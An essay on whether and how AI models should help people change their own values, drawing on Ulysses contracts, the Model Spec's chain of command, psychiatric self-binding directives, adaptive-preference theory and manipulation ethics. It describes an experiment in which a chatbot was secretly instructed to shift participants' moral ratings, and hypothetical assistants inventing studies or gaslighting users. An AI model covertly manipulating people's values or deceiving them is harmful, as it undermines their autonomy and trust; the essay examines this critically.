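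When someone sincerely changes their mind, the 10 and the 20 change, so an assistant could ask whether the person still wants it to refuse in the future. Someone who wants a burger tonight but still wants the assistant to refuse next Saturday is probably just tempted. If they want the rule gone for next Saturday and for next year, they have probably changed their mind. Ulysses was tempted, since he wanted to live both before and after the Sirens' song, and his crew overruled him only while it lasted.

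### The Russian nobleman

The philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a well-known case of someone binding himself against a change of mind. A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in a few years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise never to consent, even if he changes his mind and asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking her is only his corrupted later self. Suppose she promises, and in middle age he asks her to let him revoke the document.

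Parfit thinks the wife could plausibly feel that she is still bound by her promise. Normally the person who received a promise can release the person who made it. But Parfit holds that the psychological connections between someone's earlier and later selves come in degrees, and the middle-aged man may have too little in common with the young one to release her on his behalf. She might feel that doing what he asks would betray the man she married. The young man also had good reason to worry about his later judgment, because by middle age he would have a fortune at stake, which would make him a poor judge of whether to give it up.

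The older man can reply that this argument treats him and the young man as one person or two, depending on which favors the young man. If they are different people, the young man signed away an estate that somebody else was going to inherit. If they are the same person, the older man received the promise and can release her from it. This reply isn't decisive, since a mortgage also commits a later self's money and few people object. His better argument is that he knows the young man's reasons, because he once believed them, while the young man never heard his. He may have run the estate for years and think the peasants would soon lose the land to moneylenders. The young man ruled out any such reason in advance by classing all future disagreement as corruption.

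People may sympathize with the young man partly because they sympathize with his cause. Suppose instead that a young landowner, afraid of going soft, makes his wife promise never to let him give the land away. Thirty years later he has come to care about the peasants and asks her to release him. Few people would want her to refuse, although the case has the same structure as the young man's. So the earlier self's wishes shouldn't prevail just because he made arrangements first, and the promise doesn't settle how much weight each self should get.

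The lawyer's request has a weakness that the nobleman's doesn't. He wanted to protect ideals he already held, but she wants to protect a value she is only starting to acquire against a return to the one she has now. If she asks about the partnership again in two years, she may have relapsed, or she may have tried the free evenings and learned that she misses the work, which she didn't know when she gave the instruction. Ulysses' crew didn't have to worry about this, because nothing he could learn from the Sirens would have been a good reason to let him drown.

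### Alice and the later instruction

Alice told her assistant to refuse any request for unhealthy food, and later told it to disregard that and help her order some. She could be tempted, or she could have changed her mind. Carroll and colleagues doubt that the formal structure of such a case is always enough to show what the AI should do, because the story around an example can change people's judgement of it while the mathematics stays the same. If Alice is tired, hungry and stuck at a station at eleven at night, she will probably be grateful for a refusal. If she has spent a month thinking it over and would rather eat what she likes and accept the risk, she probably won't be, even though she sends the same two messages.

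The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, has a rule for such conflicts that doesn't depend on which version of Alice is speaking. It ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's firm rules come first, then instructions from developers who build products on the models, then instructions from users. When two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one overrides the earlier one. Alice gave both of hers as a user, so the assistant should help her order the food.

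The *Model Spec* still lets the assistant push back politely before acting when a request seems to go against the user's interests, as long as it respects the user's final decision. If Alice had simply written "order me a burger", the assistant could remind her of the old instruction and ask whether she wants to drop it.

OpenAI announced a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, compares the two versions and finds the chain of command, which includes this rule, "fundamentally unchanged". In a passage Mowshowitz quotes that bears on Alice, the model may point out what a user could come to regret, such as sending an angry email, but it should not act as if the user had already reached the conclusion it expects them to reach. That rules out refusing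 Alice on a guess that she will be sorry. The passage fits her case imperfectly, though, because she did once decide, and told the assistant so.

Alice could make her commitment harder to undo by relying on a developer's instructions. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer has set up a maths tutor to give hints but no answers, and a ninth-grade pupil tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. The tutor should go on giving hints. Alice could sign up for a diet app whose developer has told the model never to order fast food, and the model should still refuse if she types "forget all that". She could still delete the app and ring the restaurant. In Elster's terms, she would have made the burger harder to get without removing the option.

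The drawback of this rule is that Alice can't bind herself through an ordinary chat assistant just by asking. But giving the earlier instruction priority would be worse, because people would be held to a "never let me" that they had typed in a burst of enthusiasm or that a partner had typed for them.

### Self-binding directives in psychiatry

Some people with severe episodic mental illness ask for much stronger measures. A self-binding directive, also called a Ulysses contract, instructs clinicians to treat the person during a future episode even if they refuse. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a study from Germany, the patient and a member of the treatment team both sign it, and the patient can't revoke it in the circumstances it covers. Dutch law explicitly provides for these directives, while German law does not.

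Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, examined what patients think of the idea. They used a 2017 online survey that the charity Bipolar UK had sent to its mailing list. In all, 932 people with a self-reported diagnosis completed it. One question was whether it is a good idea for a person's care plan to hold even if they no longer agree with it during an episode. In response, 719 people (77%) said it was definitely or probably a good idea, 120 (13%) were neutral and 90 (10%) were against.

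The researchers could analyse written reasons from 565 people, of whom 463 were in favour. Among the supporters, 411 (89%) wrote that illness distorts their thinking. Far fewer mentioned practical benefits such as a lower risk of suicide (58) or greater autonomy and empowerment (36). One person who already gives staff permission to detain them wrote, "It gives back the power to me."

Of the 65 opponents, 33 worried about how directives would work, for example that one might be out of date by the time anyone used it. Twenty-six said their thinking when ill was still valid, and the same number objected that overruling it could be disrespectful or violate their rights. "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human," one wrote. Another enjoyed being manic and felt it moved their life on in important ways.

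The survey probably overstates support. Only 5.6% of the people on the mailing list completed a questionnaire, and those who did were mostly white British, female and well educated. The question also opened with the claim that some people think such a statement is a good idea. And respondents were giving opinions about a proposal, so the results can't show how people feel after clinicians have held them to such a statement.

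Even the supporters wanted something narrower than the nobleman did. Most seemed to assume that clinicians would step in only once illness had impaired the person's capacity to make treatment decisions. Gergel and colleagues contrast this with other models, including one that would apply a directive whether or not the person had lost capacity, and others that would put a patient's long-term values ahead of those they hold when unwell. The survey therefore supports binding people against an illness they know from experience, but not binding someone who still has the capacity to decide and now wants something else.

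Hunger doesn't take away Alice's capacity to decide. But refusing to order her a burger restricts her far less than keeping her in a hospital against her will, so it needs less justification.

### What an assistant could promise

A directive is easier to accept if it has a defined trigger, a time limit and some way for the person to revoke it. Ulysses' order to be tied to the mast had the first two, and he hardly needed the third because the danger was over within hours.

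An assistant can't reliably tell from text whether someone has lost the capacity to decide, but it can recognise a trigger that the person has described in plain terms, such as a request for takeaway after ten at night, or a message about partnership sent within a day of a firm dinner. "If I change my mind", the trigger the nobleman gave his wife, is not acceptable, because the assistant would be ignoring the person's disagreement only because they disagreed.

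A time limit is easy to set. OpenAI already requires a model's permission to carry out a long task on its own to include a timer, after which the model must stop until the user confirms new terms. A promise to refuse could lapse in the same way after three months. But the model may not remember the promise until then, since ChatGPT can drop older parts of a very long conversation without the user knowing. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (KIberblick, 2026) reports that the 2026 version of the Model Spec has a new section on how models should use memories and earlier conversations, but this doesn't guarantee that a model will recall what the lawyer said in the spring.

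Revoking the promise should be possible but need not be instant. If the lawyer agrees that cancelling takes effect after a weekend, she can still change her mind, but one bad evening won't end the arrangement. Under OpenAI's rule, the assistant should drop even this delay if she insists, unless a developer has built it into the product. An ordinary assistant can therefore only remind her and ask her to wait, and it should tell her so at the start. Otherwise she may rely on it when asking a friend would have been better.

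The assistant should also find out whether anyone else wants her to be bound. Four people in the bipolar survey worried about undue influence from family, clinicians or others, and such influence is hard to detect from her messages alone.

If her answers are good, the AI could tell her, "I'll help with this. Until March, if you ask me about partnership late at night or just after a bad day, I'll show you what you wrote today and ask you to wait until Sunday. If you still want it on Sunday, I'll help you pursue it."

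The young man might go further and ask the assistant never to help him leave the order, however unhappy he sounds. The assistant should refuse, because his year as a novice and his temporary vows give him time to find out whether he wants the life, and he would be wasting that time. It could instead agree that if he ever wants to leave, it will ask him to wait a fortnight and talk to someone he trusts outside the house. If he still wants to go after that, it should help him leave.

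## Adaptive preferences and requests to be content with less

The lawyer and the young man are choosing between lives they could have, but the warehouse worker wants to stop minding her supervisor's bullying only because she can't get away from it. Her request therefore seems to come from her lack of options at least as much as from her view of what matters.

Philosophers call a preference adaptive when limited options have shaped it in a way that makes its authority doubtful. The standard illustration is the fable of a hungry fox who can't reach some grapes, tells himself they are sour and stops wanting them. Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, used the fable against utilitarians who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. In the title chapter, *Sour grapes*, reissued in 2016, he argues that such a utilitarian must say the fox loses nothing by being kept from the grapes, since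 he thinks they are sour. But the fox thinks so only because he can't have them. If the worker became content, her employer could likewise cite her contentment as evidence that the warehouse is well run.

### Four accounts of what goes wrong

For Elster, the problem is how the preference arose. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, on his account, the preference changes unconsciously, in reaction to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. The fox doesn't decide to stop wanting grapes and doesn't know why he has stopped.

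The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum are more concerned with deprivation. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) recounts Sen's evidence from India in 1944, after the Great Bengal Famine. Widows were worse nourished than widowers and had more of the resulting illnesses, yet only 2.5% of them called their health "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 48.5% of widowers. A government that sent doctors wherever people complained most would have sent them to the men. Nussbaum objects to unnoticed adaptation when people come to prefer something they shouldn't, such as a life without self-respect or economic independence. She doesn't object to all such adaptation, since most people who hope as children to become the world's best opera singer give up that hope without deciding to, and are better off for it.

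Serene Khader defines an adaptive preference as one that is inconsistent with basic flourishing, that a person formed in conditions that don't support flourishing, and that they might give up if they examined it and their conditions improved. *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, quotes this definition. Khader denies that such preferences have to be irrational or unconscious.

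Donald Bruckner defends many adaptive preferences as rational. A preference passes his test if the person would endorse it after examining it, however it began. Breakey quotes this test with approval in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*. Breakey's own example is Amy, whose parents hoped to get rich from her tennis and forced her to practise throughout her childhood. She now loves the game, and stopping her from playing would be a real loss to her.

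Suppose that after two years the worker no longer minds the supervisor's shouting. She may have drifted into this without noticing, or she may have trained herself. Either way, she says on reflection that she is glad, because she sleeps better. The four accounts disagree about her:

| Account | What makes a preference doubtful | If she drifted into it | If she trained herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elster | It changed without her noticing | Doubtful | Not doubtful |
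| Nussbaum | It is for less than anyone should have to accept | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Khader | It conflicts with basic flourishing, arose in bad conditions and might not survive scrutiny and better ones | Doubtful if the shouting does her serious harm and she would mind it again in a better job | The same |
| Bruckner | She wouldn't endorse it on reflection | Not doubtful | Not doubtful |

Only Elster's verdict depends on whether she deliberately made herself want less. That matters here because anyone who asks an assistant for help wanting less is doing so deliberately.

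### Wanting less on purpose

Elster calls the deliberate version character planning. A fox who knew he couldn't reach the grapes and taught himself to like a fruit that grew lower down would be planning his character. Colburn (2011) reports in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* that Elster thinks people with sour grapes usually devalue what is out of reach, often more than they need to, while people who plan their character usually come to value what is available. Bovens (1992) adds in *Sour grapes and character planning* that only character planning leaves a person with a coherent set of preferences. The fox with sour grapes turns against the grapes even though they are sweet and he still likes sweet fruit.

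Colburn finds Elster's distinction between conscious and unconscious change unsatisfactory, because a change can be unconscious without threatening autonomy. People rarely decide to become hungry or sleepy, for example. He proposes that the problem is covert influence, where whatever explains a preference would no longer explain it if the person knew about it. If a cinema flashes pictures of ice cream too briefly for anyone to notice, the audience will think they want some because it is delicious. The fox can't think "these grapes are sour, and I believe that only because I can't reach them," but the worker can think "I mind less than I did, because I couldn't leave and decided to mind less," and go on minding less.

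So asking openly answers Elster's objection up to a point, but the wish to want less may itself come from covert influence. Colburn discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman brought up to obey her husband, who hates washing the dishes and wishes she didn't have such disobedient feelings. That wish is a second-order desire, but it may be an unnoticed response to having few options. If so, helping her enjoy washing the dishes would complete the adaptation. An assistant could ask the worker why she wants to stop minding. "I can't leave and I can't sleep" is a good answer, but the assistant would have reason to talk with her for longer if she said "Nice people don't make a fuss."

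Character planning also depends on an accurate view of what is possible. Breakey takes an example from the Stoic philosopher Epictetus, who observed that men flatter girls from the age of fourteen until the girls place all their hopes in being attractive. The girls have adapted to what they wrongly believe is their only route to happiness. The worker may also be wrong about her options if she last looked for other jobs a year ago. Elster's chapter opens with the prayer used by Alcoholics Anonymous, which asks for serenity to accept what can't be changed, courage to change what can, and "wisdom to know the difference". An assistant that can search job listings and bus timetables may help her more with knowing the difference than with finding serenity.

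Trying to want less can also fail. In the preface to *Sour Grapes*, Elster says his earlier work was too enthusiastic about people choosing their own characters, and he now sees some "hubris" in the idea. Some states come about only as by-products of doing something else. Insomniacs, for example, don't fall asleep by trying to. Similarly, a worker who checks every evening whether she still minds her supervisor keeps thinking about him, and she might do better to take up something unrelated, such as singing in a choir.

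None of this answers Nussbaum's objection, because people can knowingly train themselves to accept what nobody should have to accept. Colburn notes David Zimmerman's worry that Elster can't separate character planning from self-abnegation, in which someone with drastically reduced options tries to remove every desire that makes them unhappy. That person would end up like the easily pleased selves, satisfied with a warm room and a cup of tea. If the worker changes her desires on purpose, the change is more her own, but that has no bearing on whether she should have needed to make it.

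### The worker with no way out

Much of the difficulty comes from using "adaptive" for two kinds of doubt about a preference. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* separates preferences that are a poor guide to the person's own good from those that are a poor guide to what justice entitles the person to. A kidnap victim's fondness for her captor is a poor guide to both. The fox's preference is a poor guide only to his own good, because he would be better off wanting the grapes and getting them, but nobody owes him any. Some of the Bengal widows may have had preferences that suited their own good but were a poor guide to what they were owed. Khader points out that a mother who feeds her children first may be acting sensibly, because she cares more about them than about herself or because she will need them in old age. Her acceptance of hunger may serve her interests as things stand, but it gives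 a government no reason to feed her less.

The worker's contentment could likewise be good for her but worthless as evidence about how it is acceptable for supervisors to treat people. Breakey similarly holds that a person's adapted preferences give real reasons for deciding what happens to that person, but poor reasons for deciding what opportunities other people get. An assistant can therefore help her be less bothered by her job without accepting that the job is fine.

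The assistant still has to find out what the worker means by "stop minding". Breakey distinguishes giving up a desire from resignation, in which people keep the desire but conclude that their happiness doesn't count. His example is Vasanti, a woman Nussbaum describes, who thought that her husband's abuse was bad but that women had to put up with it. Breakey points out that Vasanti's belief about what she could expect or deserve had changed, but she never came to prefer the abuse. If the worker wants to lose the dread she feels on Sunday evenings, the assistant can help her. If she wants to believe that she deserves the shouting, the assistant would be helping her believe something false. And if she stops wanting a better job altogether, she may not apply when one appears.

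Epictetus, a Stoic who had been a slave, taught that whoever controls the things you want is your master. If the worker stops wanting her supervisor's good opinion, he has less power over her, and she can still think he is a bully. This is close to the best version of what she is asking for.

Even then, helping has a drawback. Anger might have led her to complain or join a union, and she may do neither once she is calmer. But she would be the one risking her wages, so an assistant shouldn't keep her angry in the hope that she will act. It could tell her, "I'll help you leave this at work and sleep on Sundays. I don't think you're wrong about how he treats you, so I'd also like to help you keep dated notes of it and check job listings on the first of each month. Would that be all right?"

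### Adjusting to a permanent disability

Suppose a climber loses the use of her legs in a fall and asks for help to stop wanting her old life back. She is adapting to fewer options. Few people would object to helping her, but if she said five years later that she was glad of her new life, many would doubt her and suspect she was making the best of a tragedy.

Elizabeth Barnes thinks this suspicion is usually unjustified. In *Precis of The Minority Body*, she defends the view that physical disability is a "mere difference", which by itself makes a life neither better nor worse. She accepts that it can still make a particular person's life worse, depending on what else is true of them, and that some aspects of it would be harmful even in a fairer society. She argues that when disabled people say they value being disabled, habitually attributing this to adaptive preference is a testimonial injustice,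 meaning that it wrongs them as people whose word deserves belief.

Barnes also objects that if a good life requires bodily health and the use of the senses, Nussbaum must treat anyone who is happy without them as an unreliable witness. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* replies that most disabled people do have the opportunities that matter. Deaf and blind people use their senses in different ways, and a wheelchair user can get around except where buildings lack ramps. Chronic pain is different, because no change in social arrangements would remove it. Stramondo (2021), in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, argues that neither of the two common accounts of adaptive preferences, one based on autonomy and the other on wellbeing, supports a blanket claim that disabled people misjudge their own lives.

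Barnes makes a strong case against dismissing people wholesale. Her case is weaker as evidence for the mere-difference view, since someone can know that she values her life without knowing how it compares with the life she would have had. The assistant doesn't need that comparison. People with paraplegia tend to rate their wellbeing higher than healthy people expect, so the assistant has no reason to treat the climber's future contentment as self-deception. It also shouldn't promise her contentment, because she has lost climbing and may miss it for years.

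Because her legs won't recover, the AI can help her put away the route maps, find out how other people with similar injuries spend their weekends, and come to want some of those things. If she also asks for help to stop minding that her office has no lift, her position is much like the warehouse worker's, because her employer could install one.

### A request to change sexual orientation

A gay man from a devout family asks an assistant to help him become attracted to women. He is an adult, he has thought about it for years, and changing would harm nobody else. The presumption in favour of helping seems to apply to him as much as to the lawyer.

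Professional bodies nevertheless tell their members not to try to change anyone's sexual orientation. In 2009 an American Psychological Association task force reviewed the research and concluded that such efforts were unlikely to succeed and carried some risk of harm, including depression and suicidal thoughts. The studies were too weak to show how common the harm was. The association strengthened its opposition in 2021, citing newer evidence of harm. The World Psychiatric Association said in 2016 that there was no sound evidence that sexual orientation can be changed, and that the supposed treatments can be harmful and encourage prejudice. It also said that treating something that isn't a disorder is unethical.

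These findings give an assistant enough reason to decline. It has no method that works, and a programme of exercises would probably leave him unchanged and believing he had failed.

The theory of adaptive preferences gives a further reason for caution. According to *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, Barnes counts sexuality among the facts about who a person is, and thinks people's preference for their own sexuality is reliable even if it makes their lives harder. She distrusts preferences that social wrongs have produced. By that standard, the man's wish to be straight is the doubtful preference. An assistant could ask him whether he would still want to change if his parents and his church were happy for him to marry a man. If he says no, his wish has adapted to their disapproval.

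The worker would also drop her request if her options improved, so this can't be the whole difference between them. She can learn to dread Sundays less without changing her view of the supervisor. The other person is asking for something that doesn't work, and a failed attempt might well confirm his sense that something is wrong with him.

If someone invented a safe, effective drug, the decision would be much harder. Each man who took it would make his own life easier but add to the pressure on those who refused. That harm to others is a serious reason against offering it, but this man might fairly object to suffering for a prejudice he didn't create. No such drug exists, so an assistant can truthfully tell him that it knows of nothing that would do what he wants.

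The AI can still help him a good deal. The 2009 task force recommended support that helps people cope and explore their identity without steering them towards a particular outcome. He may want help working out how to talk to his parents, or finding believers who have faced the same conflict. He may also decide to stay in his church and remain celibate. That is a decision about how to live, and he has the same authority over it as the young man has over his vows.

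### Deliberating with people instead of overriding them

Even though the worker is sensible, her request leaves an assistant with a dilemma. The same model may be talking to half the workers in the warehouse. If it helps each of them to mind less, fewer will complain, and the supervisor will probably keps his job. But refusing would imply that she doesn't know her own mind, and she would still have to go to work on Monday. Terlazzo makes a related objection to Nussbaum's account of adaptive preferences, arguing that it provides for one kind of respect people are due but not another.

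Khader proposes working the problem out with the people concerned, an approach she calls deliberative perfectionism. The outsider brings only a vague idea of flourishing, one that people in many cultures could accept. The people concerned then help decide what flourishing means for them, what prevents it and what to do about it. Khader wrote mainly about development organisations and poor women in the global South, but an assistant could easily make the three mistakes she warns those organisations against.

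One mistake is to treat a choice as evidence of what someone wants when they are making the best of a bad situation. The worker who turns up every morning doesn't necessarily like her job. Another is to miss a trade-off that someone else has imposed. Khader describes a woman who risks HIV because refusing her husband could cost her his income and her physical safety. Telling her to stand up for herself would ignore those risks. The third is to confuse difference with deprivation, as an assistant would if it took the young man's wish for a life without property as a sign that something had gone wrong. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* makes the same comparison between a monk who freely enters a religious order, knowing he has other options, and a woman in a patriarchal society who goes without the same comforts.

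The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews admires Khader's account of the three mistakes but has doubts about the theory. Khader accepts that some of these preferences are rational, and says that in those cases outsiders should change the conditions rather than the preferences. The reviewer asks why we should call these preferences adaptive if the only problem is the choices available. Khader also admits that deliberation works less well with people who really don't prefer to flourish. For these people, the reviewer suggests asking how their preferences harm others by sustaining an oppressive arrangement.

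That suggestion is hard to apply to the worker. Her silence may make things worse for the next person her supervisor picks on, and an assistant can mention this, but it would be unfair to make her responsible for his behaviour. A larger difficulty is that Khader's organisations can sometimes change people's conditions, by lending money or opening a school, but an assistant can't give the worker another place to work. It can only help her find the options she has, perhaps a transfer to another shift or a free legal advice line. It could also ask whether she has ever had a job where nobody shouted. If she hasn't, she may want to change herself because she believes all jobs are like this one.

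If they find nothing and she still wants to mind less, the AI should help her. Escaping the injustice would be better, but bearing it more comfortably is better than lying awake over it.

### Adaptive preferences in alignment research

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) applied the idea to AI, comparing six things a system could be aligned with: instructions, intentions, the preferences people show in their behaviour, the preferences they would have if rational and informed, their interests, and values. Gabriel saw three problems with relying on the preferences people show in their behaviour: people want things that harm them, they have preferences about how others should live, and their preferences adapt to their circumstances. Quoting Sen on how people with little hope become reconciled to deprivation, he warned that an AI relying on such preferences would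 act on data that reflects entrenched discrimination. For example, an assistant that watched the worker accept every bad shift might conclude that she liked them.

An AI that served her informed preferences might not help her, since she may already be rational and well informed about a situation with no good options. Serving her interests would do better, because most lists of what makes a life go well include health and a sense of self-worth. But Gabriel thought interests alone couldn't settle conflicts between people, and he favoured principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair.

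Most alignment research has not taken up the point. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences instead. Kanwal and Tran are an exception. They cite feminist and critical race scholarship showing that unequal power shapes what people want in matters such as work, care and obedience. They group this with smoking and addiction as areas where institutions consider it necessary to shape preferences deliberately. That grouping needs care because a doctor who discourages smoking knows what the harm is, but people have been just as confident that disabled people couldn't really be happy. Barnes's warning applies at least as much to an AI system that tries to correct distorted preferences as to a doctor.

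Newer work treats AI as a possible cause of the problem. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) applies Sen's and Nussbaum's ideas to an economy with human-level AI. It describes an AI delegate that pursues a person's stated objective while gradually reducing their ability to revise it. It argues that satisfying a preference the AI induced is not the same as the flourishing that comes with a commitment the person has thought about and can still change.

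This matters for the worker's request if she has talked to the same assistant every night for two years, and it has always been quick to soothe her and has never mentioned another job. The assistant may have helped lower her expectations, so it can't treat her request as independent evidence of what she wants. Before helping her to expect less, it should look properly for something better.

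## When an assistant's influence on values is legitimate

The warehouse worker's assistant may have lowered her expectations by accident, but an assistant that agrees to help the lawyer care less about status is deliberately trying to change what she wants. The lawyer chose the goal, but the assistant will choose much of what she reads, which questions she considers and when the subject comes up. Its methods matter because they will partly shape her new values.

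### The Value Change Problem

Nora Ammann's *Premise one* (2023) belongs to a series of posts on what Ammann calls the Value Change Problem. The argument has three premises:

1. Human values are malleable.
2. Some changes in values are legitimate and others are not.
3. AI systems can affect how people's values change, and will get better at it.

Ammann concludes that developers should build systems that neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

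Ammann supports the first premise by pointing out that people's values change as they grow up and are often uncertain or unfinished, and cites the cases that Paul and Callard describe. One objection is that a person's most basic values stay fixed, and only their views about how to serve them change. The young man, for example, might have wanted to serve God all along and changed his mind only about how. But if we describe the basic value vaguely enough, we can say this about any change. People who hold this view can also admit that the real people an assistant deals with drift and can't reliably tell their basic values from the rest.

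The third premise is the least controversial, since an assistant affects both what people read and how they think it over. The second is harder to defend. Ammann uses "legitimate" to describe how a change came about, whatever we think of the new value. The word comes from political philosophy, where a properly elected government can be legitimate and still pass foolish laws.

Ammann gives three examples of people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at jazz concerts but suspects he is missing something, so he listens attentively for weeks until he loves the music. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion on its members. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommendation algorithm supplies one video after another, and is obsessed within weeks. All three end up with the same value, so if Elsa's change is worse than Daniel's, the difference must lie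 in the process. Ammann proposes two marks of a legitimate process. The person determines it for themselves, and they can still slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel's change has both marks and Elsa's has neither. Finley's is in between, because nobody forced the videos on Finley, but the platform was serving its own commercial interests and may have exploited a compulsive habit.

People also absorb values from new workplaces and friends, usually without deciding to, and nobody thinks this always wrongs them. Ammann allows that legitimacy may come in degrees, so drifting into a value could be slightly less than fully legitimate without being seriously wrong.

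A second objection is that some good changes can't safely be stopped halfway. Ammann accepts that the standard will rule out some good changes, and would refuse to press a button that made everyone peaceful unless people could back out. That seems stricter than necessary, because someone can agree to give up the power to stop for a fixed period and still be in charge of the process as a whole. The lawyer would be doing this if she accepted a weekend's delay before cancelling.

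Legitimate influence also isn't enough to show that an assistant should help. The trader could deaden his sympathy through a process that he designed and could stop at any time, and people would still go hungry.

The other half of Ammann's conclusion, about preventing legitimate change, draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse. When people put a number on something they care about, they tend to stop noticing whatever the number leaves out. Suppose the assistant turns the lawyer's wish into a target of four evenings at home a week. She might meet it every week but spend those evenings on her phone. She might also never discover that she missed her friends most, because nothing in the plan would prompt her to notice. Her idea of a better life was still forming, and the target could stop it from developing further.

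### Rival accounts of manipulation

Elsa's cult clearly manipulates her, but philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. On one account, it is influence that bypasses a person's capacity to reason. This covers pictures that flash past too quickly to notice, but it leaves out a politician with no religious beliefs who fills his speeches with biblical phrases so that devout voters will conclude he is one of them. His plan works only because they reason from what they hear. The account is also too broad, since muting the legal press would change the lawyer without giving her any reasons, but it isn't manipulative.

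A second account defines manipulation as hidden influence. That explains the politician, who would lose votes if his audience knew what he was doing, but plenty of manipulation is done openly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists tactics that Irving could use to get Tonya to do what he wants. He could nag her continually, or make it clear that he will sulk or end the friendship if she refuses, and she would know exactly what he was doing.

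The third account, which goes back to the philosopher Robert Noggle, treats manipulation as trickery. On this account, a manipulator tries to get someone to believe, want or feel something that the manipulator regards as a mistake. If Irving makes Tonya more frightened of an option than he thinks she should be, he is tricking her, even if everything he tells her is true. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account and says it escapes the counterexamples that damaged the other two, but still rejects it. One difficulty is that if Irving really will sulk, Tonya makes no mistake in expecting it. This is a reason to count some kinds of pressure as manipulation too.

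The trickery account is awkward to apply to an AI because it depends on what the manipulator thinks is a mistake, and it is unclear whether an assistant thinks anything is a mistake. The philosopher Michael Klenk has proposed that manipulators are careless, meaning that they pick a method because it works and don't care whether it shows the other person any reasons. Carelessness is easier to check for in an assistant. If training has taught it to mention the lawyer's children whenever she hesitates, because users who hear about their children comply, then its influence is careless in this sense even if nobody at the company intended it.

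### How far a request reaches

The lawyer's request to care less about status makes that aim acceptable, but the assistant still needs acceptable means. If it invented a study showing that partners at large firms divorce twice as often as other lawyers, it would be using a lie to bring about the change she asked for. Noggle's *Manipulation in Politics* (2021) describes manipulation as a way of getting people to do something they weren't initially inclined to do. The lawyer is already inclined to care less about status, so it is hard to see how even this lie would count as manipulation on that description.

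The lawyer could try to authorise the means as well, by saying "Lay it on thick. Make me feel guilty when I stay late." Personal trainers who shout at their clients do no harm, because the clients know the shouting is an act. The lawyer can discount a dramatic tone in the same way, but not an invented study, because she doesn't know which study is invented and may rely on it when she decides whether to resign. So a general agreement of this kind can cover exaggerated scolding but shouldn't cover false information.

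A harder problem is that consent protects people largely because they can withdraw it, and changing their values can affect whether they would want to. A surgical patient can't withdraw consent under anaesthetic, but he wakes up with the same standards and can complain if the surgeon took out the wrong thing. The lawyer can withdraw at any time, but the help is changing the standards she would use to judge it. If she says after six months that she is happy to continue, that may be because the help is good for her or only because it has changed her standards.

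The young man faced a version of this problem, since each stage of joining the order could change how he judged the next. In a starker version, someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that will make him 1% more like a murderer. He might accept for the good he could do with the money, but he would then be slightly more willing to take a second pill, and then a third. He could stop at any time, so he keeps the ability to change course that Ammann asks for, but each pill makes him less likely to use it.

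Consent shouldn't lapse as soon as someone's standards begin to change, because then nobody could consent to any change in their values. A better limit is that the assistant may help change the value the lawyer chose, but may not weaken her ability to judge the help she is getting. For that, she needs to remember why she started, notice when the assistant is slanting things, trust her own judgement enough to object, and have other people to ask. She could lose all interest in status and still have all of these. Gaslighting, another of Irving's tactics, directly undermines them by making Tonya doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on his. The lawyer's request doesn't permit an assistant to do this, and if the assistant does it anyway, her later approval counts for little.

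The young man's request is harder because learning to value obedience means letting someone else overrule his judgement. Sharma and colleagues don't regard deference as harmful in itself, and note that adults sometimes choose relationships in which they give up authority. But they think deference is riskier without informed consent or safeguards. He can reasonably ask for help learning to obey a superior he has chosen and could still leave. The assistant should take care that he doesn't learn to obey the assistant instead.

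### An experiment on unrequested influence

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily a chatbot could shift people's moral judgements when they hadn't asked it to. The participants were 53 young adults who answered advertisements at the University of Hong Kong. Each person read eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, and rated how immoral the behaviour was from 1 to 9. They then discussed four of the scenarios, for five minutes each, with a chatbot secretly instructed to move their rating. The chatbot argued for leniency if the rating was above 5, for strictness if it was below 5, and in a random direction if it was exactly 5. For the other four scenarios, they chatted with a neutral bot about a topic such as cats and dogs. They rated each scenario again straight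 afterwards, and 47 of them did so once more about two weeks later.

| Average immorality rating | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Both shifts were statistically significant, and the ratings after neutral chats didn't change significantly. Teng and colleagues report effect sizes (Cohen's d, the size of a shift relative to the spread of scores) of 0.74 to 1.58 just after the conversation and 1.04 to 2.07 two weeks later. Researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. Teng and colleagues conclude that the effect grew, but the ratings didn't change significantly between the second and third occasions. Dividing the shift towards strictness by the average spread of the ratings gives about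 0.95 both times, which is large but smaller than they report.

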